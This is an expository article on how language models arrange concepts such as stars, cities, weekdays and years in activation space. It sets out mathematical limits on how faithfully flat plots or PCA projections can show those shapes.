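The most detailed evidence for a sphere comes from stars. *Sky sphere representation in language models* covers seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. The test set had 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. Each name went into 25 unfinished sentences about what is nearby in the sky, such as "in star atlases X lies close to". None of the sentences mentioned coordinates.

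The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token in every layer and computed its principal components. They kept the first four or eight and fitted a linear function from these to the object's position on a sphere of radius 1. To score the fit, they left out one object at a time, fitted the function to the rest, and used it to predict the missing object's position. Six of the seven models reached an R² of 65–85% and a median angular error of 12–21° at their best layers.

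The restriction to a few components matters because PCA does not use the true positions. A probe with thousands of inputs can assemble a map from many small clues, including separate directions for 88 constellations. Eight dimensions cannot hold 88 nearly perpendicular directions, so most of the arrangement must already be present in those components. When a star is left out, its constellation and neighbours stay in the fitting data, so leaving out a whole region of the sky, as Barenholtz did with continents, would be a harder test.

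The sphere becomes stronger in deeper layers, and in many of the models it ends up mostly in components two to four. The first component separates stars from constellations. The sphere also depends heavily on the wording of the prompts, and it almost disappeared from the top eight components with general prompts about an object's age, discovery or brightness. The model seems to represent the sky's layout more strongly when the next word depends on it.

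It is unclear what the models use this sphere for. When asked directly for coordinates, the models that could reason before answering placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true positions, far more accurately than the sphere does. The only one of the seven models whose activations showed little sign of the sphere, gpt-oss-120b, was just as accurate.

#### Ruling out a flat chart

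Astronomers record positions as right ascension and declination, the sky's longitude and latitude, so a model might have learned a flat chart of these two numbers. Such a chart would resemble the sphere closely enough for a linear fit to partly succeed.

To distinguish the sphere from the flat chart, the researchers measured the squared distance between every pair of objects in the top eight components. By Pythagoras's theorem, squared distances along perpendicular directions add up, so the researchers could estimate how much each coordinate contributed: *x*, *y* and *z* for the sphere, and right ascension and declination for the chart. Declination is almost the same as one of the sphere's coordinates, so its contribution could come from the sphere or the chart. Right ascension belongs only to the chart, and its contribution was zero or negative, while the sphere's other two coordinates contributed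 strongly. This rules out a flat chart in the top eight components, though not in weaker ones.

They also checked whether the representations formed a three-dimensional map of space, with more distant stars farther from the centre. A star's distance from the centre had no consistent relation to its real distance. Constellations lay somewhat farther out than stars, so the shape is not a perfectly thin shell.

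#### The claim to be first

*Sky sphere representation in language models* presents the sphere as the first known example in a language model of a curved, irreducible manifold with more than one dimension. The term "irreducible" comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which defines a representation as reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that vary independently or are never active together. It gives latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts.

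A sphere does not split in this way. Since *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = 1, a point with *z* = 0.9 can't have *x* or *y* above 0.44, while a point with *z* = 0 can have either as large as 1. Rotating the sphere doesn't remove this dependence, because the sphere looks the same from every side. A circle is irreducible for the same reason, but it is a curve, so it has no Gaussian curvature.

The claim to be first needs some qualification, because jacob_drori had fitted a globe two years earlier and Tiblias and colleagues had found that a sphere suited cities better than a plane. But jacob_drori did not test whether the globe described the activations better than the atlas did, and the scores of Tiblias and colleagues were close together. The night sky is therefore the first case with clear evidence against a flat alternative.

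### Does longitude close into a loop?

Travelling east from Tokyo eventually leads to Manhattan on a globe, but off the edge of a flat chart that ends at the date line. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for this difference in embeddings, the vectors that some models output to represent a whole text. They subtracted the embeddings of places at one extreme from those at the other to get a direction, then ranked other places along it.

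They divided the world's populated places into three arcs of longitude and used an embedding model from Google to rank the places within each arc separately. About 89% of the pairs of cities were in the right order from Manhattan east to Budapest, about 73% from Budapest to Tokyo, and about 92% from Tokyo across the date line to Manhattan.

If the model had stored longitude along a straight line, the American cities on the third arc should have come out in reverse order. Going from Tokyo at 140° east down to Manhattan at 74° west, the line would reach Los Angeles only after Manhattan, and Honolulu after that. The result is therefore evidence against a single straight line. It is weaker evidence for a loop, because three well-ordered arcs need not join into one circle. Cities on the American west coast might also rank nearer to Tokyo because writers link them with Asia more often. Feuerstein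 and colleagues suggest only that the representation may be circular, and are running further tests.

### Cutting and folding

If a model's activations contain a sphere, a plot of latitude against longitude cuts it along a meridian and flattens it. On a star chart that runs from 0° to 360° of right ascension, the cut falls between Alpheratz and Scheat, two corners of the Great Square of Pegasus. They are 14° apart in the sky but 344° apart on the chart. The chart also turns each pole into a whole edge and stretches everything near the poles sideways. But it never puts objects that are far apart in the sky on the same spot.

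A plot of two principal components has the opposite fault. It drops one of the three coordinates, which lays one hemisphere over the other. Neighbours stay close, because dropping a coordinate can't increase a distance. But the two points at the ends of the dropped axis, which are as far apart as any two points on the sphere, both land at the centre of the plot. If objects cover the sphere evenly, about half of an object's neighbours on the plot come from the other hemisphere.

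Folding also creates a false pattern of density. On an evenly covered sphere, half the points lie within 30° of the rim as the viewer sees it, and the flat plot squeezes them into the outer quarter of the disc's area. A reader could easily mistake the crowded edge for a ring. The direction of view is also close to arbitrary. An evenly covered sphere varies equally in all directions, so small changes in the choice of objects can change the directions PCA finds and rotate the whole view.

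The usual plot of the first two components would be even worse for the night sky. In many of the models, the first component separates stars from constellations, so the plot would show at most one of the sphere's three coordinates.

A three-dimensional plot avoids both problems. An ordinary sphere lies within a three-dimensional slice of the representation space, and a perpendicular projection onto that slice preserves both the straight-line distances between its points and the distances along its surface, so the distortion is 1. Gauss's theorem allows this because the surface can stay curved in three dimensions. Higher-dimensional spheres need plots with more than three dimensions.

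The screen is still flat, so any single view of the plot folds the sphere just as PCA does. Rotating the plot solves this because points on the near side move one way and points on the far side move the other, so the viewer can tell them apart. Two views at right angles are enough to determine all three coordinates. jacob_drori's globe comes with a plot that readers can rotate. On paper, one can draw the two hemispheres as separate discs, as *Sky sphere representation in language models* does, but this cuts the sphere between them and stretches each hemisphere somewhat.

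A linear probe used to choose the three dimensions may stretch some directions more than others to match its targets, which can turn an egg-shaped surface into a round one. The roundness of a fitted globe therefore comes partly from the probe. An egg-shaped surface also has positive Gaussian curvature everywhere, so a flat plot would distort it too.

### Noise and curvature

An error of 12–21° is small compared with the whole sky. A circle of that radius covers only 1–3% of the sky, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10–15°. But curvature has only a subtle effect over short distances, and errors of this size can hide it.

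The four-point test from the previous section shows how much a flat plot distorts the distances between stars. One star is at the centre, and three others are at equal distances from it, 120° apart in direction. The three outer stars have to be farther apart on a plane than on the sphere, and the difference depends strongly on how widely the group is spread.

| Distance from the centre to each outer star | Distance between outer stars on the sphere | The same distance on a plane | Difference |
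|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 51.3° | 52.0° | 0.6° |
| 45° | 75.5° | 77.9° | 2.4° |
| 60° | 97.2° | 103.9° | 6.7° |
| 75° | 113.5° | 129.9° | 16.4° |
| 90° | 120.0° | 155.9° | 35.9° |

With errors of 12–21°, one such group reveals the curvature only if it spans most of a hemisphere. Using many groups, which 188 objects allow, reduces random error but not errors that several objects share, such as those caused by similar names. The evidence for a sphere therefore depends on how objects far apart in the sky are arranged. A flat plot of one region, such as everything within 20° of Orion, could be accurate to within about 2% and would look the same whether the model represented the sky as a sphere or as a flat chart.

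The angular error also leaves out part of the noise that R² includes, because it ignores how far a predicted point is from the centre. For objects spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, an R² of 65–85% means that predictions miss the true positions by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of the radius (root mean square). Some of this error comes from the fitting, because linear regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the centre. If the activations themselves were that scattered, they would fill much of the inside of the sphere. A flat plot would then distort their distances because it lacks a third dimension, not because of curvature. The published errors do not show how much of the scatter is in the activations, so they support a spherical arrangement of the objects but do not establish the curvature at any point.

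## Evenly spaced points: too many dimensions rather than curvature

Three points on a page can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at that distance from all three has to sit above or below the page, so the four points form a tetrahedron. In general, *n* equidistant points need *n* − 1 dimensions and form a shape called a regular simplex.

When four points are all equally far apart, the distortion of a flat plot of them is the ratio of the longest distance in the plot to the shortest. The best flat arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are √2, or about 1.41, times as long as its sides. No arrangement has less distortion, because any four points in a plane include three that form an angle of at least 90°. If the points are the corners of a quadrilateral without dents, its angles add up to 360°, so at least one is 90° or more. If one point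 lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the three angles around it add up to 360°, so at least one is 120° or more. By Pythagoras's theorem, the side opposite such an angle is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the two sides that form it.

Gauss's theorem doesn't explain this distortion, because four points have no curvature and the three-dimensional space around them is flat. A small cap of a sphere can be flattened with less distortion than a large one, but a tetrahedron has a distortion of √2 on the page however small it is.

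The distortion grows with the number of points. Let *d* be the shortest distance on the page and *D* the longest, and draw a disc of radius *d*/2 around every point. The discs do not overlap, and no two points in them are more than *D* + *d* apart. Of all flat regions with a given greatest width, a disc has the largest area, so the *n* small discs cannot have more area than one disc of diameter *D* + *d*. It follows that

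*D*/*d* ≥ √*n* − 1

For 10,000 equidistant points, the distortion is therefore at least 99. Filling a circle with a triangular grid of points gives about 105, so the bound is nearly exact. *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (Chari, Banerjee and Pachter, 2021) critiques biologists' plots of individual cells and derives a somewhat weaker bound, √((*n* − 2)/2), from the same fact about areas.

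The argument also works for points that are not equidistant. If the longest distance in the original space is *R* times the shortest, the distortion in a plane is at least (√*n* − 1)/*R*.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, so any set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors forms a regular simplex. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to write each of a language model's activation vectors as a sum of a few feature directions from a long list, called a dictionary. If the superposition hypothesis is right, most of these directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they come close to forming a regular simplex.

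Two unit vectors with cosine similarity *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart. If every cosine in a dictionary is between −0.1 and 0.1, all the distances are between 1.34 and 1.48, so *R* is at most 1.11. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions easily meet this condition. Their cosines are typically about 1/64 in size, and among 10,000 of them, very probably none of the 50 million pairs has a cosine outside that range. Any flat plot of 10,000 directions that meet the condition has a distortion of at least 90, whichever method places the points. Trained dictionaries are less regular because related features often point in similar directions, which makes some distances much shorter.

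### Why space does not fit into a plane

The problem extends beyond equidistant points. Every continuous map from three-dimensional space to a plane puts some two different points on the same spot. Suppose a map kept all points separate, and take any sphere in the space. The sphere's equator would become a closed curve that never crosses itself, and the image of the northern hemisphere would have to cover the whole inside of that curve. If it missed a point there, the curve could be slid across the hemisphere's image and shrunk to nothing without ever passing over the missed point, which is impossible for a curve that surrounds it. The southern hemisphere would have to cover the inside too, so every spot inside the curve would get a point from each hemisphere, contradicting the assumption that the map keeps all points separate.

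Every solid ball contains a sphere, so this applies to arbitrarily small regions. A map becomes possible if it doesn't have to be continuous, or if it doesn't have to keep distinct points separate. Ignoring one coordinate is continuous but sends each line of points along that coordinate to a single point. Interleaving the decimal digits of the three coordinates into two numbers keeps all points separate but sends some nearby points far apart.

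*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* cites this mismatch as a reason why plots of cells cannot fully reproduce distances. The mismatch alone doesn't prove this for real data, because a finite set of points can always be drawn at separate spots, but the counting argument does cover finite sets. A cubic grid with 100 points along each edge has a million points, and its longest distance is 171 times its shortest. In any flat drawing of the grid, the longest distance is at least 999 times the shortest, so the distortion is at least 999/171, or 5.8, even though a cube is as flat as a page in Gauss's sense.

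### How many dimensions are enough

A plot has two or three dimensions, but other uses of high-dimensional data, such as searching for similar items, can use hundreds. The main result on how few dimensions are enough to roughly preserve distances is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) states that for any *n* points and any error ε below ½, there is a map into a number of dimensions proportional to log *n*/ε² that multiplies every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This number does not depend on how many dimensions the points started with.

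The usual proof projects the points onto *m* random directions. For any one pair, the squared distance comes out right on average, and the chance of an error above ε falls exponentially as *m* grows. With enough dimensions, this chance is at most 2/*n*². There are fewer than *n*²/2 pairs, so the chances add up to less than 1, and at least one projection must work for all pairs at once. scikit-learn's *sklearn.random_projection.johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, a function in a popular Python library, calculates the number of dimensions that this argument needs:

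*m* ≥ 4 ln *n* / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 10,000 points, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Error allowed in squared distances | Resulting range of distances, relative to the originals | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 to 1.05 | 7,895 |
| 19% | 0.90 to 1.09 | 2,338 |
| 50% | 0.71 to 1.22 | 443 |

These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. The vectors in LLaMA-7B have only 4,096 coordinates, so at 10% it would be better to leave them unchanged.

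A random projection onto a plane is far outside this range. With 10,000 points, the distortion is typically around 30,000, because the two points in a few of the 50 million pairs land almost on top of each other. Other pairs are distorted much less, and after rescaling, half of all pairs appear at between 0.54 and 1.18 times their original distance.

#### Lower bounds

The argument with discs also limits how much a cleverer map could improve on a random one. In *m* dimensions, with balls instead of discs, the ratio of longest to shortest distance among *n* points is at least *n*^(1/*m*) − 1. Drawing 10,000 equidistant points with a ratio of 2 or less therefore takes at least nine dimensions, and the number grows with log *n*.

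Some sets of points need more dimensions than equidistant points do, however. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) notes that when ε is small, a simplex needs fewer dimensions than the lemma provides. Larsen and Nelson therefore used other points to prove that the lemma is close to the best possible, even for nonlinear maps. They started with perpendicular unit vectors and added many sums of small selections of these vectors, each scaled to length 1. The cosine between a scaled sum and one of the perpendicular vectors is 16ε if that vector is in the selection and 0 if it is not. A map that keeps squared distances to within ε changes these values by at most 4ε, so one can still work out the selections from the mapped points. A space with too few dimensions cannot hold enough distinguishable arrangements of points to match all the possible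 selections, so the number of dimensions must be at least proportional to log(ε²*n*)/ε².

These hard cases are sums of a few directions from a long list, as activation vectors are under the linear representation hypothesis. At ε = 0.01, each of Larsen and Nelson's sums has 39 terms.

A small gap remained between log *n* and log(ε²*n*). Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, closed it by proving that log(2 + ε²*n*)/ε² dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. For 10,000 points at ε = 0.1, the logarithm falls from 9.2 to 4.6. Jain repeatedly halves the number of dimensions, using a linear map fitted to the points instead of a random projection, and the total error stays small. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol found the central construction after Jain suggested how to frame the problem. The improved bound doesn't help with a plot, because both bounds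 are far above three dimensions for any useful accuracy.

### What PCA makes of equidistant points

Equidistant points vary equally in all directions within their simplex, so no pair of perpendicular directions captures more of the variance than any other. Chari and colleagues prove this and conclude that the PCA plot is arbitrary. It depends on software details such as the random seed and method of calculation. For 50 points, each pair accounts for 2/49 of the variance, or about 4%.

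Different valid choices of directions can produce very different pictures. One places three points at the corners of a triangle and all the others on a single spot in the middle, as if the data had three outliers and a dense core. Another places all the points evenly around a circle. Both account for exactly the same share of the variance, and in the original space all the points are the same distance from one another.

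Points in real data are never exactly equidistant, but they can be nearly so. The biologists' data represent each cell as a vector with one number per gene, for that gene's activity. Chari and colleagues looked for groups of cells whose distances from one another were nearly equal and close to the average for the whole dataset. They found about 10.4 million such groups among neurons from the mouse hypothalamus and 3.8 million in mouse embryos. t-SNE and UMAP distort the distances within these groups too.

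#### The elephant and the reply

Chari and colleagues went further and argued that t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary too. They trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant, then measured how well the plot preserved the distances between the centres of cell types and the spread within each type. On three datasets, the elephant plot scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

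Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They measured neighbourhoods instead. With t-SNE and UMAP, a cell's type matched that of its neighbours on the page more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. They also calculated the share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original space that were still among its ten nearest on the page. It was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two, but no method reached 40%.

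Even the better methods replaced most of each cell's nearest neighbours, usually with other cells of the same type. A type can have hundreds of cells, and a plot keeps the type together if those cells all land in the same region, in any arrangement. This is a much weaker requirement than preserving each cell's ten nearest neighbours, which is weaker than preserving distances.

The cell types in the comparison came from clustering the original data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated it on simulated cells whose types they knew, and got the same outcome. They agree with Chari and colleagues that the plots distort distances and are unsuitable for quantitative analysis. Unlike Chari and colleagues, they recommend exploring data with the plots to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in the original space.

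### Keeping only the neighbours

*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies whether a plot that can't preserve distances can still preserve neighbours. It uses graphs in which an edge between two points means that they are neighbours. A plot α-preserves a graph if there is some threshold *r* such that neighbours are always less than *r* apart on the page and all other pairs are at least α*r* apart. When α is 1, a reader can recover the graph by joining every pair of points closer than *r*. A smaller α lets some non-neighbours be closer together than some neighbours, and a larger α requires a gap between the distances for neighbours and those for non-neighbours. When α is 2 or more, hardly any graphs can be preserved, because two neighbours of the same point are always less than 2*r* apart and so must be neighbours themselves.

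Even this relaxed condition can fail on a page. Suppose a point has several neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. At α = 1, they all lie within *r* of the point but at least *r* apart, so the directions to any two of them differ by more than 60°, and at most five fit around the point. The centre of a regular simplex is such a point, because it is nearer to every corner than the corners are to each other. A plot of six or more equidistant points and their centre therefore cannot keep all the neighbours.

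#### A bound for any kind of space

Snoeck and colleagues prove that nearly all graphs need many dimensions. Their most general theorem applies to every space with distances, including curved ones, so it needs a definition of dimension that does not rely on coordinates. It uses the doubling dimension, which is the smallest whole number *k* such that 2^*k* balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball. For a plane it is 3, because covering a disc takes more than four discs of half the radius but no more than eight.

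For more than 82 points, all but a tiny fraction of graphs need a doubling dimension of at least

(ln *n* − 2 ln 2) / (2 ln(8/α))

At *n* = 10,000 and α = 1, the bound is about 1.9, well below 3, so it does not rule out a plane. It first rules one out at about 1.05 million points. Snoeck and colleagues open their paper with the example of plotting 10,000 points in two dimensions, but this theorem alone does not show that such a plot must fail.

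Graphs made from data usually link each point to a small number of neighbours, such as 10 or 30. Snoeck and colleagues have a separate theorem for graphs in which every point has the same number of neighbours. For 10,000 points with 10 neighbours each, the theorem's lower bound is only 1.5.

#### A stronger bound for ordinary space

A much stronger result holds for ordinary Euclidean space. At α = 1, nearly all graphs need at least *n*/15 − ¼ dimensions, which is about 666 for 10,000 points. The proof is again by counting. A drawing in *m* dimensions consists of *nm* numbers, and whether two points are closer than *r* depends on a quadratic formula in their coordinates. Such drawings can produce only a limited number of different graphs, far fewer than exist unless *m* grows in proportion to *n*.

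This bound excludes a plane, but "nearly all graphs" means graphs chosen at random. In a random graph on 10,000 points, each point has about 5,000 neighbours, and two neighbours of the same point are no more likely to be neighbours than any other pair. In data, a point's neighbours are often close to each other too. Snoeck and colleagues also prove that the bound does not extend to graphs with few neighbours per point. If each point has *k* neighbours, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *n* is enough.

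#### Graphs with clusters

The remaining theorems are about clusters, which most readers of a plot look for. Snoeck and colleagues divide the points into *k* clusters and add edges at random, with probability *p* within a cluster and a lower probability *q* between clusters. The required dimension still grows with log *n*, but more slowly when the clusters are distinct. For ten equal clusters of 1,000 points, with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the bound at α = 1 is about 1.2, which again permits a plane.

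If a gap is required between neighbours and non-neighbours, the bound for these 10,000 points exceeds 3 once α is above about 1.37, even when every pair within a cluster has an edge. A flat plot then has to get some neighbours wrong, however distinct the clusters are. The difficulty comes from the links between clusters. At *q* = 0.1, each point has about 900 neighbours scattered at random over the other nine clusters, which is unlikely in real data. The clusters can still be visible, and Snoeck and colleagues note that their results are compatible with proofs that t-SNE separates well-defined clusters.

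For activation vectors, the bounds are therefore a reason for caution more than proof of failure. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what fraction of neighbourhoods a plane can preserve, and how that fraction changes when the points lie on a manifold.

### Measured dimension and curvature in language models

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) measured the number of dimensions that activation vectors actually occupy and the curvature of the shapes they form. The study covered six small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Passages from Wikipedia provided about 1,800 activation vectors per layer.

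One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to compare each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In two dimensions, the second is typically about 41% farther away than the first. In 20 dimensions, it is only 3.5% farther, because a ball's volume grows much faster with its radius. By this method, the intrinsic dimension peaked at 19 to 22 in the middle layers of all six models, although the vectors had 768 to 2,048 numbers. A related method gave peaks of 23 to 30 and last-layer values of 11 to 17.

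The dimension estimates are rough. Among 1,800 points scattered through 20 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is still about half as far away as a typical point, so the method gives little information about the shape at small scales. Estimates from so few points also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high. Even so, the estimated dimension is much higher than two. If the points followed a bell-shaped distribution in 20 dimensions, the longest distance among them would be about five times the shortest, and any flat plot would have a distortion of at least 8.

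To measure curvature, Mabrok fitted a flat space to each small neighbourhood of points and found that about 1 part in 100,000 of the variance lay outside it. On an ordinary sphere, a cap with the same share of variance outside its best-fitting plane would have a radius of 0.9° and a minimum distortion of 1.00004. If the measurement is taken at face value, curvature within a neighbourhood matters far less than the number of dimensions.

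Flatness measured in small neighbourhoods can be misleading. Any twenty points fit exactly in a flat 19-dimensional space, so a neighbourhood can look flat simply because it has few points. A manifold can also be nearly flat in every small neighbourhood and still bend a great deal overall, as a sphere does.

The measure also differs from Gaussian curvature because it detects any bending of a surface within the surrounding space, even that of a cylinder, which has no Gaussian curvature. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of curvature in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. Extrinsic curvature makes the straight line between two points shorter than the path along the manifold, while intrinsic curvature changes how lengths and volumes grow within it. A circle has only extrinsic curvature. A low extrinsic measurement is still informative, because a surface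 that does not bend in space has no Gaussian curvature either.

The vectors may not even form a manifold. Bernas and colleagues cite Robinson and colleagues, who found that the vectors in a model's input lookup table often do not fit a single smooth manifold. Gauss's theorem assumes a smooth surface, so it may not apply to them. Mabrok excludes these input vectors for the same reason and assumes that a manifold emerges in later layers.

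### Normalised activations

One curved shape in language models is built in. Most transformers rescale the activation vector before each attention component and MLP to keep its size under control. LLaMA models divide the vector by the root mean square of its numbers, which puts vectors of 4,096 numbers on a 4,095-dimensional sphere of radius 64. A learned multiplier for each coordinate then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid.

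The sphere has a constant sectional curvature of 1/64², so by the higher-dimensional counterpart of Gauss's result, no map from it into flat 4,095-dimensional space can preserve all distances along the sphere. But the curvature adds very little to the error of a plot. For two points whose cosine similarity is between −0.1 and 0.1, the distance along the sphere is between 1.10 and 1.13 times the straight-line distance. Replacing one distance with the other is therefore almost a uniform change of scale, with a distortion of 1.03. Any drawing of 10,000 such points on a page has a distortion of at least 90.

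Activation vectors are often more alike than this. Bernas and colleagues describe earlier findings that vectors for unrelated text tend to point in similar directions, within a narrow cone. Such vectors occupy a small part of the sphere, where the curvature matters even less. If the cosines between all pairs were above 0.8, the two kinds of distance would differ by less than 2%.

Points on a sphere need not form a curved surface, either. Suppose a model represented the day of the week as an angle *a* on one circle and the month as an angle *b* on another, in perpendicular planes. The vector (cos *a*, sin *a*, cos *b*, sin *b*) always has length √2, so the points lie on a sphere in four dimensions. Yet a small step along the surface they form has length *ds*, where *ds*² = *da*² + *db*², the same as on a flat page. The surface therefore has zero Gaussian curvature, and after two cuts it could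 be laid flat without stretching.

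## Years, weekdays and character counts: curves that bend through many dimensions

A curve has no Gaussian curvature, so Gauss's theorem doesn't limit how well a flat plot can show one. Plots of weekdays, years and other ordered concepts can still be badly wrong, because the curves through their activation vectors often bend through more dimensions than a plot has.

### What a perfect circle can hide

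Consider a closed curve in four dimensions. As the angle θ goes from 0° to 360°, the curve runs through the points

(cos θ, sin θ, 0.9 cos 3θ, 0.9 sin 3θ)

The first two coordinates go once around a circle of radius 1, while the other two go three times around a circle of radius 0.9. The first two vary slightly more, so PCA plots those. The plot is a perfect circle and accounts for 55% of the variance.

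The curve is 2.9 times as long as the circle. A small step in θ moves the last two coordinates 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times as far as the first two, so by Pythagoras's theorem the whole step is √(1 + 2.7²) ≈ 2.88 times as long as it looks in the plot. This factor is the same all the way round, so lengths measured around the circle are proportional to lengths along the curve. The plot does distort straight-line distances and cosine similarities.

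| Difference in θ | Distance in four dimensions | Distance in the plot | Cosine similarity in four dimensions | Cosine similarity in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.37 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 60° | 2.06 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| 120° | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 180° | 2.69 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the plot, points 60° apart are half as far from each other as opposite points are. In the full space they are 0.77 times as far, and points 120° apart are closer together than points 60° apart. If the seven weekdays were evenly spaced along this curve, the plot would show a regular heptagon, but in the full space Monday would be closer to Wednesday (a distance of 1.75) than to Tuesday (1.96).

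The view also depends on a small difference in variance. If the radius were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the last two coordinates would vary more than the first two, and PCA would plot a circle that the curve goes around three times. Points 120° apart would land on the same spot, so the plot would also lose their order. Adding a third component to the original plot turns the circle into a crown with three peaks, which would let a reader see that the curve bends, although the plot would still leave out 22% of the variance.

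### Weekdays, months and years

Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without specifying in advance which concepts to look for. They grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity, then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group represented the weekdays, another the months and another the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. The circle was usually clearest in the second and third components. The first component mostly measured how strongly the concept was present. The circle's radius varied with that strength, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

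They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right, but only 29 of 49 weekday questions. For each question, they moved the activation vector to another day's or month's position on a fitted circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. GPT-2 also has these circles but got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, so a circle in a plot does not show that the model can calculate with it.

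In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) replotted the weekdays and months from Mistral 7B with a third component. They form the familiar circles when seen from above, but they also rise and fall through the third dimension. The years in GPT-2 form an open curve that also winds. In a text embedding model from OpenAI, the names of colours form a bent loop in the order of the colour wheel, and the dates of the year form another.

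### When length along the curve has a meaning

Length along a curve can be meaningful however much the curve bends. Modell and colleagues treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the years with the number of years between each pair. They rescale every representation to length 1, so that only its direction matters. They prove, under two hypotheses, that path lengths along the manifold recover the distances between the concept's values.

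Their first hypothesis is that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously. If so, the representations connect in the same way as the concept's values, so an interval of time becomes an open curve and a yearly cycle becomes a closed loop. The hypothesis does not determine lengths, since stretching a curve does not change how its points connect.

The second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function *g* of the squared distance *d*² between the values. The theorem follows from what happens over very small steps. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity *c* have a squared distance of 2 − 2*c*. When *d* is small, *c* is close to 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², where *g*′(0) is negative, so the squared distance is close to −2*g*′(0)*d*². A small step of size *d* in the concept therefore has length √(−2*g*′(0)) *d* in the representation. This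 factor is the same everywhere, and a path consists of small steps, so

length of a path on the manifold = √(−2*g*′(0)) × length of the matching path in the concept

The four-dimensional curve satisfies both hypotheses once it is rescaled to length 1. Length along the curve is exactly proportional to θ, but cosine similarity drops below zero, rises above it again and then falls to −1. The second hypothesis has to be local because, over longer distances, cosine similarity can be completely inconsistent with length along the curve.

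#### Testing the theorem on years

Modell and colleagues first checked the order of the years in GPT-2. They linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and measured how far each year was from 1900 through these links. The resulting order had a Spearman rank correlation of over 0.99 with the calendar, and a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97. (Both are 1 when two orders agree exactly.)

Rank correlations depend only on order, and the lengths did not match a plain count of years, because recent years were farther apart than early ones. Replacing each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year gave a close match, with an ordinary correlation of 0.99. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so this scale measures how long before its release a year was. It makes the step from 1998 to 1999 about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

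The evidence for this scale is weaker than the correlation suggests, because they tried it after the plain count had failed. Some scale will always fit, since a smooth curve has no intrinsic curvature and its points can be relabelled until equal differences in the label match equal lengths along it. The result is still interesting because the formula is simple and its constant has an independent meaning. A surface would be a harder test, because no relabelling can make a sphere match a flat concept.

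For dates, the lengths matched an evenly spaced year with a correlation of 0.97, but the match for colours was weaker. Modell and colleagues had to reduce the embeddings to a few principal components first to get both results, and they found further structure in the components they had dropped. Noise can also create false links between distant parts of a curve, which makes long distances appear short, so the researchers often had to remove links by hand.

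### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The theorem requires continuous paths, and a concept with only seven separate values has none. The shape of a curve through seven weekday vectors depends on the formula the researcher uses to join them. Wurgaft and colleagues, whose interventions moved a model smoothly from one day to the next, used smooth cubic curves. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used the same construction to test whether the parts of the curve between the days have any meaning in the model.

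They moved the weekday's vector in Llama 3.1 8B around the curve in equal steps. At layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed rapidly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Wurgaft and colleagues had also intervened at a late layer, where a mixture of two vectors turns fairly directly into a mixture of two answers. A smooth response at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between two days.

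The space between neighbouring weekdays on the circle could plausibly represent time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but only of up to 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather caused similarly small shifts. They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving a weekday's vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the plane of the weekday circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model does store the time of day, but almost at right angles to the circle.

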